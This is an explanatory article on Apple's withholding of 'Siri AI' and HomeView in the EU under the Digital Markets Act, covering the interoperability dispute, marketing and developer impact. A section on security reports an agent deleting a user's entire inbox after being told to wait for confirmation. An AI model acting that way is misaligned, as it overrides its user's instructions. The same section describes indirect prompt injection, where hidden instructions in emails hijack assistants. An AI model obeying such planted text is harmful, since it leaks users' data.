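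Apple's stronger argument is that equal access doesn't make two assistants equally safe. Apple designed Siri AI and can fix it quickly, but it may know little about how a small competitor protects its assistant against malicious instructions. Certification is one way to address this. Apple proposed another, an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which the Commission did not accept.

The Commission emphasises competition. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* reports its June statement that gatekeepers can't use their operating systems to favour their own AI services. This is close to the purpose of Article 6(7). If only Siri AI could read an iPhone owner's messages, another company's assistant would be worse at finding a dentist's appointment mentioned in them, even if it were otherwise better.

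### Why the Mac and Vision Pro get Siri AI

Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro because the Commission has not designated either device's operating system. The iPhone is treated differently because of how the law divides up services. The sensitivity of the data has little to do with it, since a Mac can hold the same messages and calendar as its owner's iPhone.

The Commission treats each of Apple's operating systems as a separate service, because an operating system exists to run a particular kind of hardware. But it treats Apple's five app stores as one service. Apple wanted them counted separately, so that only the iPhone's store would fall under the law. The EU General Court sided with the Commission in July, finding that people use all five stores for the same purpose, while an operating system is tied to its device.

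Apple therefore has to share Siri AI's functions with competitors on the iPhone and iPad but not on the Mac. If Apple believes that such sharing is dangerous, it is consistent to offer the assistant on the Mac but not on the other two devices.

Siri AI is unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU because the watch relies on a paired iPhone for the assistant. The Next Web listed the watch among the devices that would get Siri AI there, which would make sense if only designation mattered.

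### Why the United Kingdom is outside these rules

Under Article 1(2), the DMA applies to services that gatekeepers offer to businesses established in the EU or to users established or located there. It therefore applies to Apple even though the company is based in California. It does not cover iPhone owners in the UK, including Northern Ireland, because the UK left the EU in 2020, more than two years before the DMA became law. The UK has its own law on large digital platforms, but Apple still offers Siri AI there.

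Apple can therefore sell the same phone with Siri AI in Belfast and without it in Dublin. The pairing and notification features of iOS 26.5 already work in Dublin but not in Belfast.

### Is HomeView itself covered?

HomeView's software is not on the Commission's list and is unlikely to qualify, because a service normally needs 45 million monthly users in the EU for three years and Apple has never sold a HomeView there. The software may share a lot of code with the iPhone's, but the Commission designated iOS as the operating system of a phone, and HomeView is a kitchen display. On the text of the law, HomeView is in the same position as the Mac, so Apple could switch on Siri AI in the display for general questions without having to open it to other assistants.

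The obstacle is in the phone, and it may have two parts. The first, according to Apple, is that iPhones in the EU have no Siri AI for HomeView to use.

The second follows from the wording of Article 6(7), although Apple has not mentioned it. The duty covers iPhone features available to Apple's hardware as well as its services, which is why the Commission could order changes for watches and headphones. HomeView is Apple hardware, and it gets answers about a person's messages and calendar from a nearby iPhone. If Apple sold it in the EU with that link working, Amazon could ask for the same link for its Echo Show, and Google for its Nest Hub. Apple would then have to give rival displays, as well as rival assistants on the phone, the same access to personal data as Siri AI.

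A reduced HomeView that never searched the iPhone would avoid most of this. It would still need an iPhone for setup, but the Commission has already ordered Apple to make pairing equally easy for other companies' devices. The DMA would not prevent Apple from selling such a display in Europe.

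## What did Apple propose, and why did the Commission refuse?

Apple offered to launch Siri AI on iPhones in the EU and open the same functions to rival assistants over the following 18 months. Rivals would have used those functions through an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, which Apple had not yet built. The European Commission refused because Siri AI would have had a privileged position in the meantime. If the Commission had agreed, European iPhones would probably have had Siri AI by the time HomeView went on sale.

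### Apple's account

Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) on 8 June. The company wrote that it had made several proposals over the previous months and that the regulators had accepted none, but it described only the intermediary and the 18-month plan. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively on solutions that preserve privacy and security".

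Apple also said it had told the Commission about Siri AI six months earlier and included a technical proposal for giving other companies secure access to the data, according to Reuters' *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say* (2026). The Financial Times dated the first proposal to November 2025, in a report that Gruber (2026) quoted in August.

Apple's case is that an assistant with this access could read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app. Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told reporters that the Commission wanted "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of people. He also described a third party deleting someone's photos without their knowledge, in an interview with the French site Numerama that Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes in translation.

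### How the Trusted System Agent would work

In June, Apple described the intermediary in a single sentence. It had said a little more on 13 May, in its comments on the Commission's draft measures for Android, where it proposed that a "trusted OS agent" should handle requests from outside assistants (Apple, 2026). Apple didn't use the name Trusted System Agent in those comments, but the idea appears to be the same.

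Under Apple's proposal, an outside assistant would pass a request to Apple's agent instead of searching the phone or operating other apps itself. The agent would check that the user had authorised the request, carry it out and block anything harmful. Apple said rivals could still have equivalent space on the screen and equivalent ways for users to call them up.

The developer Kyle Howells tested the idea with the request "Find the place my friend said we should go swimming and give me directions." If a woman in Lyon made this request to ChatGPT on her iPhone, ChatGPT would query Apple's agent because it can't search her messages itself. The agent would find the friend's message and return the name of a lake, and ChatGPT would then have the agent open the directions. ChatGPT would not receive the rest of her conversation with the friend.

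Howells considers this a poor design because Apple's model would do the difficult work of choosing the right message. If it chose the wrong one, a better assistant would have no way to notice. The developer Michael Tsai, who collected Howells's comments and many others in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), similarly objects that the intermediary would hold rivals to the limits of Apple's technology. Apple replied in the May comments that rivals could compete on the quality of their AI, their expertise and their user experience. That argument is more convincing for a task like planning a holiday, where most of the work happens outside the phone, than for finding one sentence among thousands of messages.

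Apple hasn't said whether Siri AI would have to use the same agent. Tsai is doubtful, because Apple built the BrowserEngineKit software layer for other companies' browser engines but doesn't rely on it for its own. If Siri AI could search messages directly while ChatGPT had to go through Apple's agent, a regulator could reasonably question whether they had equal access.

Apple has also not explained how much of a message the agent would hand over, which assistants could use it, or which functions would open first during the 18 months. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) adds only that the proposal was specific to the EU and would have limited the data that assistants could reach. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, and Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said that outsiders can't assess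 a proposal Apple has kept private. Their remarks come from a news article that randomname excerpted on a discussion forum, in *Apple blames DMA for delaying Siri AI in Europe*.

### The Commission's answer

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied at a press briefing on 9 June. He said that the delay was Apple's own decision and that nothing in the DMA barred new products. His account of the talks also differed from Apple's. He said there had been "a few contacts" and that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards. Instead of trying to find one, he said, Apple had asked for an exemption from its interoperability duties for at least 18 months.

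Those are two separate accusations, since a company that was unable to find a solution presumably tried to find one. Regnier was clearer about why the Commission had refused. According to the Associated Press (2026), he said that with an exemption, no assistant except Siri AI "would have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users". He added that Siri AI was "powered by Google".

Regnier later posted a shorter version on LinkedIn, which Gruber reproduced in full on 12 June. In it, Regnier dropped the phrase "equal chance" and wrote that EU consumers could not have chosen any AI agent other than Siri AI. This goes too far, because people in Europe can install and use ChatGPT on an iPhone, although it can't search their messages or act in their other apps as Siri AI can. Regnier had allowed for that difference in the first version.

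### A phased rollout or an exemption?

Both sides agree that, for 18 months, Siri AI would have been available while rivals waited for some or all of the same access. Apple calls this request a gradual rollout and the Commission calls it an exemption. The duty to provide that access applies from the day Siri AI launches, so the Commission would have had to overlook a breach until any phasing-in was complete. Regnier's word, "exemption", is therefore more accurate in law, although he left out what Apple had promised to deliver at the end.

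Tsai noticed that Apple never claimed the Commission had rejected the intermediary itself. In public, at least, the Commission objected to the delay.

The two sides contradict each other on how serious the proposal was. A Commission official told the Financial Times that contact on the idea had been limited and that Apple had offered no details beyond the general concept. The official said Apple had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay the compliance". According to Gruber, Apple sent a team to Brussels last winter, including engineers, to ask whether the Commission would accept the system if Apple built it. He says the Commission more or less told Apple to build it first and wait for a verdict, which would come after competitors had commented.

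Gruber doesn't say where this account comes from, but he attended an Apple briefing in June. He finds Apple more credible because it made its claims on the record, while the official was anonymous. This is weak evidence, since Regnier also spoke on the record. Apple could show how detailed its proposal was by publishing it. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, concluded that either the Commission was misdescribing the talks or Apple's representatives should have been far better prepared.

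Apple's own statements give some support to the charge that it wasn't trying. Joswiak told Numerama in June that none of Apple's engineers was currently working on opening Siri AI to competitors. The Financial Times reported that Apple wanted assurances before it started. Wanting them is understandable if, as Gruber says, the work could take up to two years and would serve only the EU.

Other developers had little sympathy for this. Wojtek Pietrusiewicz pointed out that when developers ask Apple whether it would approve an app idea, Apple tells them to build it, submit it and see. Tsai made the same comparison, though he conceded that building something a regulator may reject is risky. Jack Wellborn doubted that anyone, including the Commission, knew what a compliant design would look like for some of the features Apple has held back.

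The Commission could have done more to reduce that uncertainty, without granting any delay, by opening a specification proceeding for Siri AI like the one already under way for Android. Apple might not have liked the result, but its engineers would have known what they had to build.

### Can someone hijack an assistant?

Apple describes a real danger. To be useful, an assistant has to read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone has hidden in that material. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

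Apple collected much of the recent evidence in its May comments:

- Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported on a large public competition to attack AI agents. All 13 leading models in it were susceptible to instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents and code. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.
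- Lupinacci and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that 17 of 18 models were vulnerable when attackers gave them hostile instructions directly.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 of "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem.
- In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious email extract a user's personal data after a single click.

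An assistant can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation.

Apple chose these examples to support its argument, but they come from AI developers, a government agency and independent security researchers, so the general finding is hard to dispute. But it also applies to Siri AI. The developer Cory Birdsong asked how Apple could call an assistant secure if it holds private information, reads outside content and can reach the internet. George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, asked much the same in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (2026). Apple did not address this question in its June statement.

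### Is a rival riskier than Siri AI?

A hostile email might fool Siri AI as easily as ChatGPT, but with an outside assistant the user also has to trust another company. Apple argued in May that the maker of an operating system can limit what reaches each app and keep sensitive screens out of view, and that its customers will blame it if something goes wrong. A small developer may have weaker defences, or may want the data. Joswiak's warnings are more persuasive about this kind of company than about hijacking, which Apple has no proven way to prevent either.

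The newsletter essay *Who holds the key?* compares an AI assistant to someone with a master key to every door on the phone, while a browser has only a few keys. Letting people choose their assistant is therefore a bigger step than letting them choose their browser. The essay also notes that Apple had offered to take this step eventually. By proposing the Trusted System Agent, Apple accepted that rivals could safely use the same functions if Apple ran the checkpoint and had time to build it.

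Some critics would leave the decision to the phone's owner. Howells would accept a large warning, a special setting and even a restart, because the data is his. Amy Worrall, another commentator, said the EU starts from the principle that a gatekeeper may not treat itself as more trustworthy than everyone else. Apple replied to this sort of argument in its May comments, saying it is unrealistic to expect people to understand permissions that cover the whole phone and interact with one another. People do tap "Allow" just to dismiss a prompt, but that is an argument for better controls, which Apple could design.

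Tsai points out that iPhone apps can already read a person's email and calendar, and use AI on what they find, if the person gives them the account password. That gives them more access than searching the messages stored on the phone would. The main exception is Apple's own iMessage. So Apple often makes this access inconvenient for rivals without preventing it.

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton argues that Apple's privacy case fails because users are asking for these services, Apple could set standards for outside companies, and it already works with Google. The last reason is the weakest. Google supplies the models behind Siri AI, but, as Scott Morton notes, Apple says it handles the personal data itself and discards it afterwards, which is different from letting Google read a customer's messages.

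The hardest part of Apple's position to defend is its treatment of the Mac. Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where outside AI systems can already work with people's files. Heer and Colville both ask why this is acceptable on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The OpenClaw incident seems to have happened on a Mac, since the Meta director described having to run to a Mac mini.

A phone's operating system keeps each app in a sandbox so that one bad app can't reach the others. Opening the iPhone to outside assistants would weaken this protection, which Mac users have never had to the same degree. But Siri AI also reaches across sandboxes. Veale compares Apple's security model to a Jenga tower because it depends on one company's control and may fall when others come in. He also criticises Apple for making an exception for its own assistant.

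Colville accepts that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities, but he expects permissions and reviews to keep the risk manageable, as they have on desktop computers for decades. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because for most of that time attackers could not use ordinary language to make a program delete everything in someone's inbox.

### Would the law let Apple protect its users?

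Article 6(7) of the DMA includes an exception for integrity, so Dirk Auer, director of competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, exaggerated when he told Brussels Signal (2026) that the act "mandates the openness while leaving the safeguards behind". But in June it was unclear how much protection the exception allowed against a badly behaved assistant. Apple had complained in May that the Android draft relied on consent screens and gave Google no apparent way to shut out a company Google knew was breaking the law.

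The final Android decision in July addressed much of this. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" before it gets the most sensitive functions. The developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses, and Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if consistent evidence shows that it could cause users immediate harm.

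If Apple had the same powers, it could keep out most careless and dishonest companies. Those powers would not stop a clever attacker from hijacking a well-made assistant, but Apple can't guarantee that Siri AI is safe from hijacking either. The Commission therefore has a good answer to the part of Apple's argument that concerns rivals, although it gave that answer only after Apple had announced the delay. The analysis raises the opposite concern, that the functions requiring Google's certification are the ones most valuable to a competitor and that the criteria are vague enough to abuse.

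Better safeguards might not satisfy Apple. In its May comments, the company called any attempt to apply the Android draft to iOS "fundamentally incompatible" with how it designs products. Gruber could not imagine Apple ever accepting the final terms either. He understood the Android decision to require that outside assistants be able to run freely in the background, and he would be surprised if the Trusted System Agent allowed that. If he is right, agreeing on timing alone would not have settled the dispute.

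### What would an 18-month head start be worth?

If the 18 months had begun when the new iPhones went on sale in September 2026, they would have lasted until March 2028. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues that this would give Apple enough time to build a lead over other assistants on the iPhone and iPad.

Scott Morton, writing mainly about Google, describes how such a lead could grow. Most people carry one phone, so the assistant with the best access to it will attract more users, and what it learns from them can improve it further. By the time rivals get equal access, people may already be in the habit of using that assistant. Siri AI would also have come with the phone, so users wouldn't have had to look for it.

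Auer argues that keeping Siri AI out leaves Europeans with less competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing ahead" and Apple was a latecomer with a serious new product. He is right that it would not have started out dominant among assistants in general. But it would have been the only one able to search an iPhone owner's messages and then act on them, and that advantage concerned the Commission.

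The refusal has not given rivals this access either. OpenAI and Apple are on equal terms on European iPhones only because neither has it. Under Apple's plan, ChatGPT might have had it by early 2028 if Apple kept its promise, though only in the form the intermediary allowed. For someone in Dublin who just wants a better assistant, the plan looks preferable to the current situation.

The Commission also had to consider that if it let Apple launch first and comply later, Apple and Google could ask for the same with every new feature, and rivals would always be a year or two behind. Friso Bostoen, who teaches competition law at Tilburg University, questioned why Apple needed 18 months when it could have foreseen the duty and built the access alongside Siri AI. His criticism is fair, because the iPhone had been subject to Article 6(7) for more than two years when Apple announced the assistant.

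The Commission could in principle have compromised by allowing a short delay in return for published specifications and binding deadlines, with penalties for missing them. Google has since received similar terms while Gemini remains on the market. Apple instead asked the Commission to take its word, and after years of disputes over the DMA, the Commission had little reason to do so.

### Is Apple trying to put pressure on the EU?

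Penfrat called Apple's announcement "very much a lobbying tactic". BEUC considers the privacy argument a pretext. It points out that Apple blamed the DMA for holding back Live Translation on AirPods, then released it in the EU a few months later. Colville suspects that Apple hoped to turn disappointed customers against the Commission both times. The AirPods delay fits that explanation, but Apple may instead have needed more time to comply.

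Holwerda notes on OSnews that Apple is also withholding Siri AI in China for regulatory reasons. Apple mentioned this in a footnote, but it gave the EU its own press release with a quotation from a senior executive. Gruber, who is usually sympathetic to Apple in this dispute, wrote on 11 June that its public statements about the Commission had never been so strident. Apple evidently wanted Europeans to blame the Commission, though its security concerns may still be sincere.

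Auer argues that the obstacle must be serious, since no company would lightly give up a major feature in such a large market. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to Reuters, although that figure includes countries outside the EU. But Apple still sells its phones in the EU, so its loss depends on how many people choose another phone because the iPhone lacks Siri AI there.

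Open Web Advocacy, a group of web developers, had earlier called this kind of withholding a bluff and predicted that Apple would not seriously endanger its iPhone sales in Europe. Six months after the June announcement, Apple has not backed down and has also kept an entire new product out of the EU. However, HomeView is a small product by Apple's standards, and Apple loses much less by withholding it than it would by withholding an iPhone.

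The announcement put pressure on Brussels. Officials told the Financial Times about hundreds of emails from angry consumers, and one said a Commission spokesperson had received several death threats. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* that the delay had turned a debate among Brussels insiders into a consumer issue.

Apple doesn't let app developers based in the EU test Siri AI's new features for their apps on the iPhone or iPad, even if they sell mainly to Americans. Simon Støvring, a developer in the EU, said he struggles to judge whether an idea for an AI app is worth pursuing, because he can't check whether Siri AI already does the same thing.

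## How did Apple market its new home devices in the EU?

Apple markets its new speaker, HomePod mini 2, in the European Union as a small speaker with good sound and the familiar Siri. In the United States, Siri AI is a main selling point. Schwuchow wrote on Mobiflip on 13 October that Apple was marketing that day's products completely differently in the two places.

The claim is easiest to check on the devices that Apple did not withhold from the EU. HomePod mini 2 costs $149 in the US and went on sale on 30 October. *Apple's smart home revolution starts today with HomeView and Apple TV 4K* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K, a box that connects to a television, followed on 13 November, the same day as HomeView. Its 128-gigabyte version costs $299 in the US, according to *Apple HomeView für 299 Dollar* (Schock, 2026), which drew on AI tools and MacRumors' coverage.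 *Siri AI*, in the Polish magazine iMagazine (2026), names only HomeView as a product that Apple won't sell in the EU at all.

### One speaker, two descriptions

Apple emphasized the Siri AI assistant in its American press release. TechSpot's *Apple unveils HomePod mini 2 with Siri AI* (2026) calls Siri AI the speaker's headline feature and quotes Apple's promise of a "profoundly more capable" device. In its US online store, Apple advertises "room-filling sound and Siri AI, your AI smart home assistant".

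Apple's American and Irish product pages differ in the part about the assistant, as this table shows. In November, Apple was advertising a Black Friday offer on the Irish page.

| On the product page | United States | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Meet Siri AI" | "Siri" |
| Description | "Your personal assistant" | "Your intelligent assistant" |
| Main selling point | Broad knowledge and the user's personal context | Voice control from any room, and audio from iPhone apps |
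| Sample request | What time did Mom say she was coming over? | Text Megan, I'm about to leave |
| Timing | "Coming in a future software update" | No such note |

The sample requests show most clearly what Irish buyers are missing. Siri has been able to send a dictated text for years, but to answer the question about Mom, the assistant has to find the right message and work out which time she meant.

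Ireland makes a better comparison than Germany, because both pages are in English and a missing translation can't explain the difference.

Apple's New Zealand page has the American text about Siri AI but is otherwise nearly identical to the Irish page. Both begin with sound and have the same passages about deep bass, smart home control and privacy. On the New Zealand page, the Siri AI text comes after the passage about bass. So Schwuchow was right about the assistant, but "completely different" is too strong for the product page as a whole.

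Apple also uses the Irish page's plain description of Siri in Malaysia, where the Digital Markets Act does not apply, with a different friend's name in the request to send a text. Apple seems to have one text for countries where it has promised Siri AI on the speaker and another for everywhere else. The Irish page therefore looks like ordinary product marketing rather than a message to EU regulators. It also avoids promising European customers a feature for which Apple has no release date.

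The visible text on the Irish page mentions only Siri, but one trace of the American campaign remains. A picture description, meant mainly for people who use screen readers, refers to a "multi-coloured Siri AI glow" on top of the speaker. The Malaysian page has the same description.

This looks like an oversight, and it weakens a clue that got some attention in October. MacRumors' *Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?* (2026) reported that Apple had used similar words to describe a picture of its larger HomePod, which might mean that this speaker will also get the assistant. MacRumors acknowledged that the wording could be a mistake, which seems quite possible, since Apple also used the phrase for a speaker in countries where it hasn't promised Siri AI.

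### Nobody got Siri AI on 30 October

Apple's marketing differed more between the EU and the United States than its products did. When HomePod mini 2 went on sale, it lacked Siri AI in every country, so buyers in both markets got the same speaker with the same assistant.

Apple disclosed in the small print that the HomePod mini 2 would launch without Siri AI. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026), Apple said the feature would be "available later" in a "future software update". *Apple confirms HomePod mini 2 won't have Siri AI at launch* (Christoffel, 2026) called Siri AI a "major tentpole feature" of the speaker and noted that early buyers would have to wait for it.

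American buyers were therefore paying partly for features that Apple had promised but not yet delivered. TechSpot describes the price as a $50 increase over the original speaker's $99. MacRumors' *HomePod mini* reports that Apple had already raised the old model's price to $129 in June, so the new one cost only $20 more. Buyers in Germany could not make this comparison at first. Schock found no reliable euro prices for the speaker or the Apple TV on the day after the announcement, and advised buyers to wait until they knew the price and what Siri would be able to do.

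### Which home devices get Siri AI?

The schedule confused even the specialist press. CNET reported that the original HomePod mini would get Siri AI, then corrected its article. *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* (Christoffel, 2026) reported the company's answer the same day. The likely reason, according to iMagazine, is that the speaker's S5 chip is too weak to run it.

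MacRumors' *Apple Home* introduces a list that the site drew up to clear up the confusion, and iMagazine repeats it in full:

| Device | Siri AI in the countries where Apple offers it |
|---|---|
| HomeView | From 13 November |
| Apple TV 4K, fourth generation | From 13 November |
| Apple TV 4K, second and third generations | With the tvOS 27.2 update |
| HomePod mini 2 | With a future update |
| HomePod, second generation | Unconfirmed |
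| Original HomePod and HomePod mini, first Apple TV 4K, Apple TV HD | No |

Those countries are the seven where Apple sells HomeView, plus South Africa. None is in the EU. As on HomeView, the assistant works only in English, and Apple still calls it a beta.

### Why not on a speaker or Apple TV in Europe?

iMagazine concludes that Siri AI won't work on home devices in the EU because iPhones and iPads there don't have it. For the speaker and the Apple TV, this follows from Apple's own conditions.

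Every household in Apple's Home app has an owner, who sets it up and can invite others. On a HomePod or an Apple TV, Siri AI works only if the owner has an iPhone or iPad that meets the conditions for personal questions on HomeView, including having Siri AI switched on. Everyone else in the house can then ask it general questions, whatever phone they have, but they need a suitable device of their own for requests about their personal data.

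If a mother in Leeds owns the home and has Siri AI on her iPhone, her son can ask the speaker how volcanoes form, even if his own phone is too old for Apple Intelligence. If the family lived in Lyon, she couldn't turn on Siri AI, so the speaker would keep the older Siri for all of them. A cousin visiting from Leeds with a suitable phone presumably couldn't change that, because the cousin doesn't own the home.

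Viticci (2026), in *Apple Reveals HomePod mini 2 with New Colors*, read the requirement more generously. Apple had written that people without an Apple Intelligence phone would still benefit from the assistant's general knowledge, and Viticci took this to include anyone who had turned Apple Intelligence off on a paired device. But Apple's sentence begins "Once Siri AI is enabled on a supported HomePod mini speaker", and the owner has to meet the conditions before enabling it. The sentence therefore applies more to other people who use the speaker than to its owner.

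HomeView needs a suitable iPhone only for personal requests, while the other two new devices can't run Siri AI at all without one in the house. Yet Apple went ahead with those two in the EU and kept HomeView out. Those two devices, like the Apple Watch, show that dependence on the iPhone doesn't by itself keep a product off the EU market.

It is less clear why Apple made the rule stricter for the speaker and the Apple TV. The speaker's chip may be the reason, since it has the same S10 as the Apple Watch, which also needs a paired iPhone for Siri AI. But that doesn't explain the rule for the new Apple TV, whose A19 chip is a generation newer than the A18 in HomeView. Perhaps Apple wanted one rule for all its Apple TVs, including the older boxes. The law doesn't seem to require the restriction, since the Commission has not put the Apple TV's or the HomePod's operating system on its list.

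### What do European buyers get?

For someone who mainly wants music, the European HomePod mini 2 is not much worse than the American one. Apple mentioned "rich sound" in its press release but did not directly say that the new model sounds better than the old one. Early reviews found that it does, according to MacRumors (2026). The S10 chip also has uses besides Siri AI. It analyses the music as it plays and controls Sound Glow, a light on top of the speaker that pulses with the bass and treble and takes its colours from the album cover.

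Viticci was most interested in the surround sound. Four of the new speakers can detect their positions in a room and play a film's soundtrack together, if their owner also has the new Apple TV. The speaker can now also serve as a Mac's default speaker. None of this appears to need Siri AI. Viticci found a footnote suggesting that Sound Glow's animations for background noises such as rain require an iPhone with Apple Intelligence. European iPhones have Apple Intelligence and lack only Siri AI, so the animations should work in Europe too.

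The older Siri can also use some personal information. On the Irish page, Apple describes people asking the speaker to read out messages or notes from their iPhone. But it can't answer questions using the information in those messages. TechSpot lists other tasks that need Siri AI, such as finding a song that a friend recommended or adding the ingredients from an emailed recipe to a shopping list.

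The new Apple TV is a similar case. According to Schock, it has a faster chip, Wi-Fi 7 and built-in microphones that let people talk to Siri without picking up the remote. A buyer in Madrid gets the chip and the Wi-Fi but not Siri AI, so has less reason than an American buyer to replace a box that still works.

Both devices also work as home hubs, so a household in the EU doesn't need HomeView for that, and an old iPad in the kitchen could do some of what the display does. HomeView's absence therefore leaves a smaller gap in Apple's European range than it might seem. This may also have made it easier for Apple to decide not to sell HomeView in the EU, though the company has not said so.

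Like the watch, the speaker had a European market before Siri AI. People already bought the HomePod mini for music, and Apple already had a version of Siri that ran on it and web page text that didn't mention AI. For HomeView, Apple would have had to create the market, the Siri version and the text.

### Does an imported HomeView work?

Anyone in the EU can still buy a HomeView in Belfast or New York and bring it home. According to iMagazine, Apple's new home devices are, for now, products for Poles who import them or plan to use them abroad.

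The personal features would not work with an ordinary European iPhone. The display might still answer general questions, depending on how Apple checks that a user belongs to a supported country.

It is less clear whether a family that moves from Belfast to Dublin with its British iPhones and HomeView would keep Siri AI. Apple could go by the country of their Apple accounts, by their location, or by both. It requires both an EU location and an EU account for the pairing and notification features of iOS 26.5. If Apple withheld Siri AI only from people who meet both conditions, the family would keep it as long as their accounts stayed British. But Apple could just as well switch it off for everyone in the EU, so it would be rash to spend $299 on the assumption that it would keep working.

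The warranty is also uncertain, as Thesis9 warned. EU law gives consumers a guarantee of at least two years, but they have to claim it from the seller, which is little help if the seller is a shop in New York. People in Ireland have a small advantage because Belfast is close enough for a return trip and British plugs fit Irish sockets.

### What can European developers test?

European developers can check parts of their work, but they can't check how Siri AI behaves with their app on a real iPhone. Apple's June restriction covers the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. It does not mention the Mac, so developers whose apps have a Mac version can presumably try Siri AI there.

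Noel133708, an EU-based developer who builds apps for several countries, asked on Apple's developer forum how to test them for customers who have Siri AI (*Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*). Apple has tools for checking App Intents, which describe to Siri what an app can do. A developer in Copenhagen could use these tools to confirm that "add to shopping list" in a recipe app adds the right ingredients. But the developer couldn't find out whether Siri AI chooses that app when someone in Chicago asks for the ingredients, what follow-up question it asks if the request is vague, or how it reports an error.

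Noel133708 suggested remedies, including remote access to a test device or a controlled testing mode, and said they were not asking for a way around the regional restriction. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for interoperability requests.

That answer was odd because companies use the form to request access to iPhone and iPad functions for their own products. Noel133708 wanted to make an app work well with Siri AI, which is good for Apple, and needed only a way to try it. Such requests also have a poor record, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's count. The engineer may have had nothing else to offer.

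No one had replied by early September to a more basic question from Bruno, who asked in *Is Siri AI unavailable to users or developers in European Union (EU)?* whether an app made in Europe would work with Siri AI for users in America. It probably would, because the assistant is missing from phones in the EU but available on American customers' phones. Blocking every European app would also make Siri AI worse for Americans. But Apple's June statement rules out using the features in apps as well as testing them, so Bruno had good reason to ask.

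HomeView also makes it harder for developers in the EU to test their apps. John Voorhees of the Apple site MacStories, whose article iMagazine summarises, worked out that other companies' apps run on the display through CarPlay, Apple's system for showing iPhone apps on a car's screen. For now this covers audio and video apps and small widgets. A podcast developer in Stockholm who already supports CarPlay may have done much of the work needed to support HomeView, but would have to import one to test the app on it. Voorhees expects Siri AI to become the next big platform for developers. If it does, those in the EU will be building for it largely without being able to test their apps, while their competitors in London can try theirs with the assistant.

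## When might Siri AI and HomeView reach the EU?

Apple has given no EU release date for Siri AI or HomeView, and neither side had announced an agreement by 19 November, when Thesis9 last updated its explainer. The German site Mobiflip makes the most specific forecast, guessing spring 2027. That looks optimistic, because Apple would have to give rival assistants access to the iPhone, and as of June none of its engineers was working on that.

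### From "eventually" to "constructively"

In June, Craig Federighi said in Apple's statement that the company hoped "to eventually bring Siri AI to the EU". He said there was no timeline because regulators had refused to engage constructively. By October, Apple no longer made that accusation and said it was working constructively with the EU.

Federighi had already promised in June to keep talking to regulators about "a path forward". In its October notice, Apple described the same talks in friendlier terms, without the complaint or the word "hope", and announced no new proposal. It reused the same two sentences a month later, when HomeView went on sale.

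The Commission had already used the word "constructive" before October. On 30 June, Tim Cook, who was due to step down as Apple's chief executive, had a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission confirmed the talks the next day, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*, and its spokesperson described a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest, on which the work continues". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side gave details of any agreement and suspected that there was very little to give. The main subject was how Apple could launch Siri AI without risking large fines, according to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, a Cypriot summary of a Financial Times report.

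Schwuchow, at Mobiflip, thought the new sentence might offer a little hope. *Nowy sprzęt Apple'a nie trafi do Polski* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, also presented it as a reason for hope. AppleInsider called Apple's phrase "at best optimistic", given how heated the dispute had been.

AppleInsider's reading is better supported, because both sides had been calling their talks constructive since the summer with no visible result. Still, the softer tone suggests the talks hadn't collapsed by October, since Apple would have had little reason to drop its accusation if they had.

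### What has happened since June?

In its *EU Citizens Q&A*, online by August, the European Commission repeated Regnier's June criticisms but also promised to keep discussing "a safe and compliant solution" with Apple. On 18 August, Lefebvre (2026) wrote in *Siri AI en Europe* that Apple still had no clear timetable.

The Android decision of 16 July may affect the release date more than the talks have so far, because it gives Apple a detailed example of what the Commission would accept. But Apple had called the draft incompatible with how it designs iOS, so it may not want to follow that example.

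The courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In July, Apple lost its case against a designation made 34 months earlier, and the interoperability duty stayed in force. If rulings on the March 2025 specification decisions take as long, they will come in early 2028.

According to Politis, when the Financial Times asked about Siri, a White House official pointed to a memorandum that Donald Trump issued in February 2025. In it, Trump told officials to look into tariffs as retaliation for "extortionate and unfair fines". The European Commission writes in its Q&A that the DMA is not linked to trade policy and that pausing enforcement is "a red line".

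The memorandum is about fines, and the Commission has not fined Apple over Siri AI. It would have little to fine Apple for while the assistant is unavailable on European iPhones. American pressure could matter more if Apple launched Siri AI in the EU without giving rivals full access, because the Commission would then have to decide whether a fine was worth a trade dispute.

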